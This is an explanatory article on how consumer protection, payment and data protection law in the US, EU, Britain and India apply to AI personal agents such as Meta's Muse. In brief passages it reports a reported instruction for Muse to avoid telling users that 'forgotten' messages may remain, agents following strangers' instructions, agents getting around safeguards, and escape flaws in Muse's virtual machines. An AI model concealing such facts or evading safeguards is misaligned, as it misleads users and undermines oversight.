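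Amazon is reasonably concerned about security, since its customers will probably complain to Amazon if an agent orders the wrong thing. It also earns a lot from ads that people see as they browse, and an agent could skip most of those. The court's approach suits users who want to choose their own agent. Without it, a large shop could accept only agents that it owned or that paid for access.

The ruling does not force shops to accept agents. A shop can still try to detect and block them, or close a customer's account for breaking its terms, as Resy has threatened to do. A customer whose account is closed could lose loyalty points and access to past orders.

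A bank that did not want to refund $400 could also use the court's reasoning against a user. If the user is the one who enters a shop through an agent, the bank may argue that she is also the one who buys there, even when the agent has misread her request or followed a stranger's instructions. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting hacking law, so other courts would not have to apply its view to payments.

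## What does the law require, and what are regulators doing?

Payment law covers the money an agent spends, while consumer protection and privacy laws cover the data it reads. A group of US states is investigating whether Meta broke consumer protection or privacy laws with Muse.

### The investigation led by Montana

On 23 November 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation into Muse. Five days earlier, Reuters had reported on Muse messages that seemed to contain other people's bank balances. Knudsen's announcement did not name the other states, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

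Knudsen sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that attorneys general use before they decide whether to sue. He wants:

- every document on how Meta uses data from Muse users
- documents on any page Muse creates "for every person in the user's life"
- documents on minors' use of Muse and on how well its age checks work

96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* reports that the request also covers profiles of non-users. Meta has 30 days to respond, or until about 23 December if the period began with the announcement.

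Reuters could not establish whether Muse leaked real bank balances or invented them, but the documents could settle this. 96.7 KISS FM also mentions the possibility that details reached other accounts through shared chat links. This fault would be narrower than a server sending answers to the wrong person, because it would expose only chats that someone had shared.

Knudsen is looking at whether weak safety or security in Muse violated Montana's consumer protection laws, according to MadRobot. The state's main consumer statute bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase also used in federal law, and courts must consider how federal authorities have interpreted it. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Montana also has a Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2024, which requires reasonable security and gives residents rights over their data.

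Before Knudsen announced the investigation, Meta called the incidents isolated, Constantin reported. Knudsen called the reports "troubling allegations", and the demand for documents does not establish that they are true.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement of states' claims that it knowingly failed to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. *AG Brown announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, 2026) describes it as the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s. On the same day, Whitford and Miller predicted that attorneys general would turn to AI chatbots (*AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, 2026). A separate group of states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June over matters including advertising, health data and minors (Goddard,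 *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, 2026).

### What federal authorities have done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had apparently not announced any action over Muse or Gemini Spark by early December. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed two other AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC later said it had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, but it is unclear whether those include Meta or Google.

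Two Democratic U.S. senators opened an inquiry in October into whether Meta's smart glasses capture sensitive images of bystanders without consent and whether Meta trains AI on those images, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. The inquiry does not concern Muse, but it raises the same problem of a Meta product collecting data about people who never agreed to use it.

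The FTC can punish Meta more easily than most companies because Meta is already under an FTC order. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks an existing order. A 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. According to the FTC, Facebook broke it within months, and the company agreed to a second order that took effect in 2020.

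The FTC's 2020 order requires Meta to assess the privacy and security risks of each new or modified product, as EPIC pointed out in a 2025 letter about advertising based on chatbot conversations. Meta should therefore have a written assessment of Muse. It could be revealing, because Meta's engineers were fixing flaws that allowed escapes from Muse's virtual machines in the weeks around the launch. The FTC could demand the assessment without first proving that anyone was harmed.

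In 2023 the FTC proposed a stricter order that would bar Meta from launching anything new until an independent assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied. The order would also bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) calls the proposal "a political stunt" and argues that the FTC cannot rewrite a court-approved settlement. The changes were still pending in October 2025, when EPIC and other groups urged the FTC to finalise them. If they had been in force in September 2026, Meta could not have launched Muse without the assessor's confirmation.

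### Is "secure" a deceptive promise?

Under the FTC's 1983 test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead.

It is hard to prosecute a company only for using general words such as "private" and "secure". A reasonable customer knows that no software is perfectly safe, and Meta has publicly acknowledged that Muse makes mistakes. A regulator would have to show that Meta's safeguards were unreasonable for a product that handles whole mailboxes. The late fixes to the virtual machines would count against Meta, while its layered design and large rewards for reported flaws would count in its favour.

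Specific promises are riskier for a company. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption for video meetings while keeping keys that could unlock them, and Zoom settled. Meta has been more careful, reserving the claim that "not even Meta can access it" for Confidential VM, a version it has not yet launched. Singleton admitted that Meta could technically look inside today's Muse machines. If a flaw in Confidential VM let Meta read users' data after launch, the company could face a similar FTC accusation.

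Meta's promise about advertising could also confuse people. Under a policy that EPIC opposed, Meta planned to start using conversations with its AI chatbot on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to target ads on 16 December 2025. People can also message Muse in WhatsApp, and Meta promises to keep those conversations away from its ad systems, so two Meta assistants in the same app have opposite rules. Whether this misleads anyone depends on how clearly Meta labels them.

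Meta may be most vulnerable legally over how Muse responds when users ask it to "forget" something. Time found an instruction telling Muse not to mention that the original messages may remain. People who ask for data to be removed would want to know if it still exists, and a regulator would have the written instruction as evidence. Meta could reply that users can still see the messages in the chat, which is a reasonable defence for a short conversation but less so for one that goes back months.

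A practice can also be illegal without a false promise. Federal law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Non-users can hardly stop a friend's agent from keeping a page about them, so the avoidability part of the test is easy to meet. Substantial injury would be harder to show if only the friend's agent has read the page.

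Other countries have similar rules. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. The CMA worked with Meta on Muse's terms before the British launch. That probably removed the most one-sided clauses, but it does not mean the CMA approved how Muse behaves. EU law bans misleading commercial practices, and India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 bans misleading advertisements.

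### Where and when data protection law applies

The EU regulates personal data through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain uses its own version, which is still very similar. India's equivalent is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) of 2023. The table shows how each law applies to the two agents.

| | Main duties in force | Muse | Gemini Spark | Highest fine |
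|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Since May 2018 | Launched in December 2026 | Google excluded the EU in July 2026 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK GDPR | Since January 2021 | Launched on 24 November 2026 | Apparently not launched by late November | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| India's DPDP Act | From May 2027 | Not launched by late November 2026 | Available to AI Ultra subscribers | ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) |

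For Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, 4% would be about $8 billion.

Spark can process Europeans' data even though Google does not offer it in Europe. For example, a Spark user in Chicago may have years of email from a friend in Berlin. The GDPR can apply to a company outside the EU that monitors the behaviour of people inside it, and a regulator might argue that an agent is monitoring the friend if it keeps updating its notes on them. This argument is untested for personal agents, and a single search of the mailbox probably would not count as monitoring.

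India is introducing its privacy law in stages, under a timetable the government published in November 2025. The rules that set up the Data Protection Board, which will hear cases, took effect immediately. Registration for consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. The duties that matter most for agents, on consent, security, deletion and children, start in May 2027, about ten months after Spark reached India. Until those duties start, Indians mainly rely on a section of the Information Technology Act of 2000 that lets them claim compensation when a company is negligent with sensitive data.

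### Can a user consent for her friends?

Suppose Anna emails a friend about her miscarriage, and the friend has connected her mailbox to an agent. The friend has accepted the agent's terms, but Anna has not.

#### United States

American federal law mostly lets Anna's friend decide whether to share her email. The Wiretap Act generally allows someone to intercept a message if one party agrees, and the Stored Communications Act lets an email provider disclose a message if the sender or recipient consents. The reasoning is that when Anna sent the email, she took the risk that her friend would show it to someone.

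California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone listens in or records it. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Google's scanning of Gmail for advertising. She rejected Google's argument that people who did not use Gmail had agreed to the scanning by writing to someone who did. The next year she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as one class, partly because each person might have known something different about the scanning. Anna could perhaps show that she had not agreed, but she might also have to sue alone, over a single email.

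When an agent's maker reads the email to do a task the friend requested, it has a stronger legal argument than Google had. The argument is weaker if the company also uses the text to train its models, because the training serves the company and the friend may not know about it.

State privacy laws protect residents whether or not they use the product. Montana requires a company to get a person's consent before processing sensitive data about them, such as information about their health or religion. In California, Anna can ask a company for the data it holds about her, including its inferences, according to a 2022 opinion from the state's attorney general. But her right to deletion covers only data the company collected from her. She might be able to see a page about herself but not have it deleted, because the information came from her friend's mailbox.

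#### The EU and Britain

Under the GDPR, the friend cannot consent for Anna or any other adult. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. A company can also rely on "legitimate interests" if it has a lawful purpose, the processing is necessary for that purpose, and the person's interests do not outweigh it. The person's reasonable expectations are an important part of that weighing.

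This test is easy to pass if the friend asks when Anna's train arrives and the agent looks for the time in Anna's email. A page that Muse reportedly updates every hour with an assessment of what the friendship "appears to need" is much harder to justify, because Anna would not expect it and the agent could answer most requests by searching the mailbox when asked.

Training on the email raises a different problem. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adults in the EU, and accepted that it could rely on legitimate interests. Meta could cite that ruling in defence of Muse, but the ruling would be of limited help because it concerned posts that were already public, and Anna sent her email to one person.

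Meta would find it even harder to justify using the information about the miscarriage, because the GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, religion, sexuality and some other subjects. Legitimate interests are not enough to justify using such data, and a company usually needs explicit consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to information that reveals such facts indirectly, so it could cover a note about a visit to a particular clinic.

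If applied strictly, this rule might make any email agent illegal in the EU, because almost every mailbox contains something about somebody's health. Regulators have tolerated spam filters and mailbox searches that process the same messages. They may object only to what an agent stores. A company could reduce its legal risk by preventing the agent from storing sensitive facts about anyone but the user, but then the agent couldn't remember, for example, a guest's nut allergy.

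Krištopaitytė reported that Muse offers non-users no way to opt out of its memory, but non-users in the EU and Britain have a legal right to object to processing based on legitimate interests and to request a copy of their data. A company that gets someone's data from another person normally has to tell the person the data is about within a month, although it can publish a general notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. Meta would probably rely on that exception, because it would otherwise have to write to everyone whose data appears in its users' mailboxes.

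Anna's rights also conflict with the friend's privacy. To find a page about Anna, Meta would have to search the friend's virtual machine, which its policy forbids and Confidential VM would prevent. The GDPR makes some allowance for companies that cannot identify a person in their data. Better encryption would therefore protect Anna from Meta but leave her with no practical way to see or correct what the agent has written about her.

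#### India

India's law relies more on consent than the GDPR does, and it has no general ground of legitimate interests. It lets a company use data that someone voluntarily gave it for a particular purpose, but Anna gave her email to a friend, not to Google. From May 2027, Google would seem to need Anna's consent unless an exemption applies.

The DPDP Act also has stricter rules on children. It treats everyone under 18 as a child, requires verifiable parental consent, and bans tracking or behavioural monitoring of children, with some exceptions. A parent can consent to an agent that sorts emails from her child's school. But if the agent keeps notes on the child's behaviour in class, the ban might apply even with her consent. The emails also name the child's classmates, whose parents have not consented.

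### Who is responsible, the user or the company?

Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf. Indian law calls a controller a "data fiduciary".

A personal agent does not fit neatly into these roles. A user who asks the agent to organise a dinner sets the purpose. But Meta decided that Muse would keep a page for each person in the user's life, which headings the page would have and how often Muse would update it. Meta can argue that it only carries out the user's instructions when Muse organises the dinner. That argument is much weaker for the person pages, and it does not work for training, which no user asked for.

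Two parties can be responsible for the same data. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that organisations running pages on Facebook shared responsibility with Facebook for data about visitors, even though Facebook controlled the technology.

#### The exemption for household activity

Most users will not have duties under the GDPR, because it does not apply to individuals' "purely personal or household" activity. Someone who keeps an address book does not have to answer formal requests from everyone in it, and the same should be true when an agent keeps the address book. Under the GDPR's introductory text, the law still covers companies that provide the means for such activity, so Meta has duties even when its customers are exempt.

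The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the public street. For the same reason, it might not cover a keychain device that records strangers outside the home, such as the one Meta has planned. It also might not cover a user who has an agent publish a friend's details online.

People who use an agent for work are not exempt. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) warns British businesses that they, rather than the company that built the agent, are mainly responsible for its use of personal data. A self-employed plumber who connects customers' emails to Muse would therefore be a controller, with legal duties that a neighbour connecting a private mailbox would not have. Many people use one mailbox for both purposes and may not know whether they have these duties.

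American state privacy laws similarly place no duties on individuals who use an agent at home, because they generally cover businesses above a certain size.

India's law also exempts individuals who process data for a personal or domestic purpose, but unlike the GDPR, it does not explicitly state that companies remain covered. An agent's maker might therefore argue that it only processes data for an exempt user. If the Data Protection Board accepted this, Anna would have almost nobody to complain to, because the DPDP Act puts nearly all its duties on fiduciaries. The argument should fail where the company uses the data for its own purposes. A fiduciary also stays responsible regardless of its contract with the user, so terms that make users answer for an agent's mistakes would not remove that responsibility.

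#### The British regulator's work on agents

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has spent much of 2026 on these questions. In a January statement, the ICO (2026) predicted that personal agents could pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances, and promised to clarify the law for developers. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, noted that the accompanying report was not formal guidance. Turner reported that the ICO's concerns included agents using more personal information than necessary and the difficulty of working out who is the controller when several companies are involved.

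On 8 October the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including Google and Meta, had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The commitments cover clearer explanations of how the companies train models on personal information and better ways for people to use their rights. According to Heaton, the ICO accepts that some problems remain unsolved, such as how to remove someone's details from a model already trained on them.

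The ICO also contacted several agent developers that day, after reports of agents getting around safeguards. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO asked for evidence by 20 November on six themes, including security, record-keeping and who counts as the controller. It will use the answers in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). Muse launched in Britain four days after that deadline, before the ICO had settled who is responsible for the data in it.

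A week before the deadline, the ICO also published *AdTech 3.0* (2026), on AI in online advertising. It covers agents that act for consumers and how existing law applies to profiling and inferences. That could matter for Muse if Meta earns money from what the agent buys.

### Is existing law enough?

Meta says publicly that its users are in control. In its 2023 dispute with the FTC, it argued that Congress should set privacy standards for the whole industry and that the agency should not impose special rules on one company. Meta has a fair point, because an order that binds only Meta would not cover a competitor's similar agent. But Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, so waiting for it would in practice leave regulation to the states.

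Critics disagree about how much new law is needed for AI agents. EPIC's 2025 demands to the FTC relied on the agency's existing powers, and Nevinson's statement assumes that British law already applies to agents. Inside Privacy is less sure that rules written for human decision-makers will fit machines that act with significant independence.

Existing law seems adequate for dealing with broken promises and poor security, though enforcement depends mostly on whether regulators obtain the evidence and act on it. The law is weaker on loyalty because, as EPIC pointed out, an AI agent has no duty of loyalty to its user. Consumer law generally forbids Meta from misleading a user about a purchase, but it does not require Muse to look for the best offer.

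Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that companies holding sensitive data should owe their users duties of care and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that these duties would conflict with those a company's directors owe its shareholders, especially if the company earns money from its users' data. Their objection is fairly strong for an agent whose maker may take a commission on sales.

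A duty of loyalty also would not help Anna, because the company would owe it to its user. An agent could serve her friend perfectly and still remember everything Anna had ever written. Non-users need rights of their own. They formally have them in the EU and Britain, but only in part in the United States.
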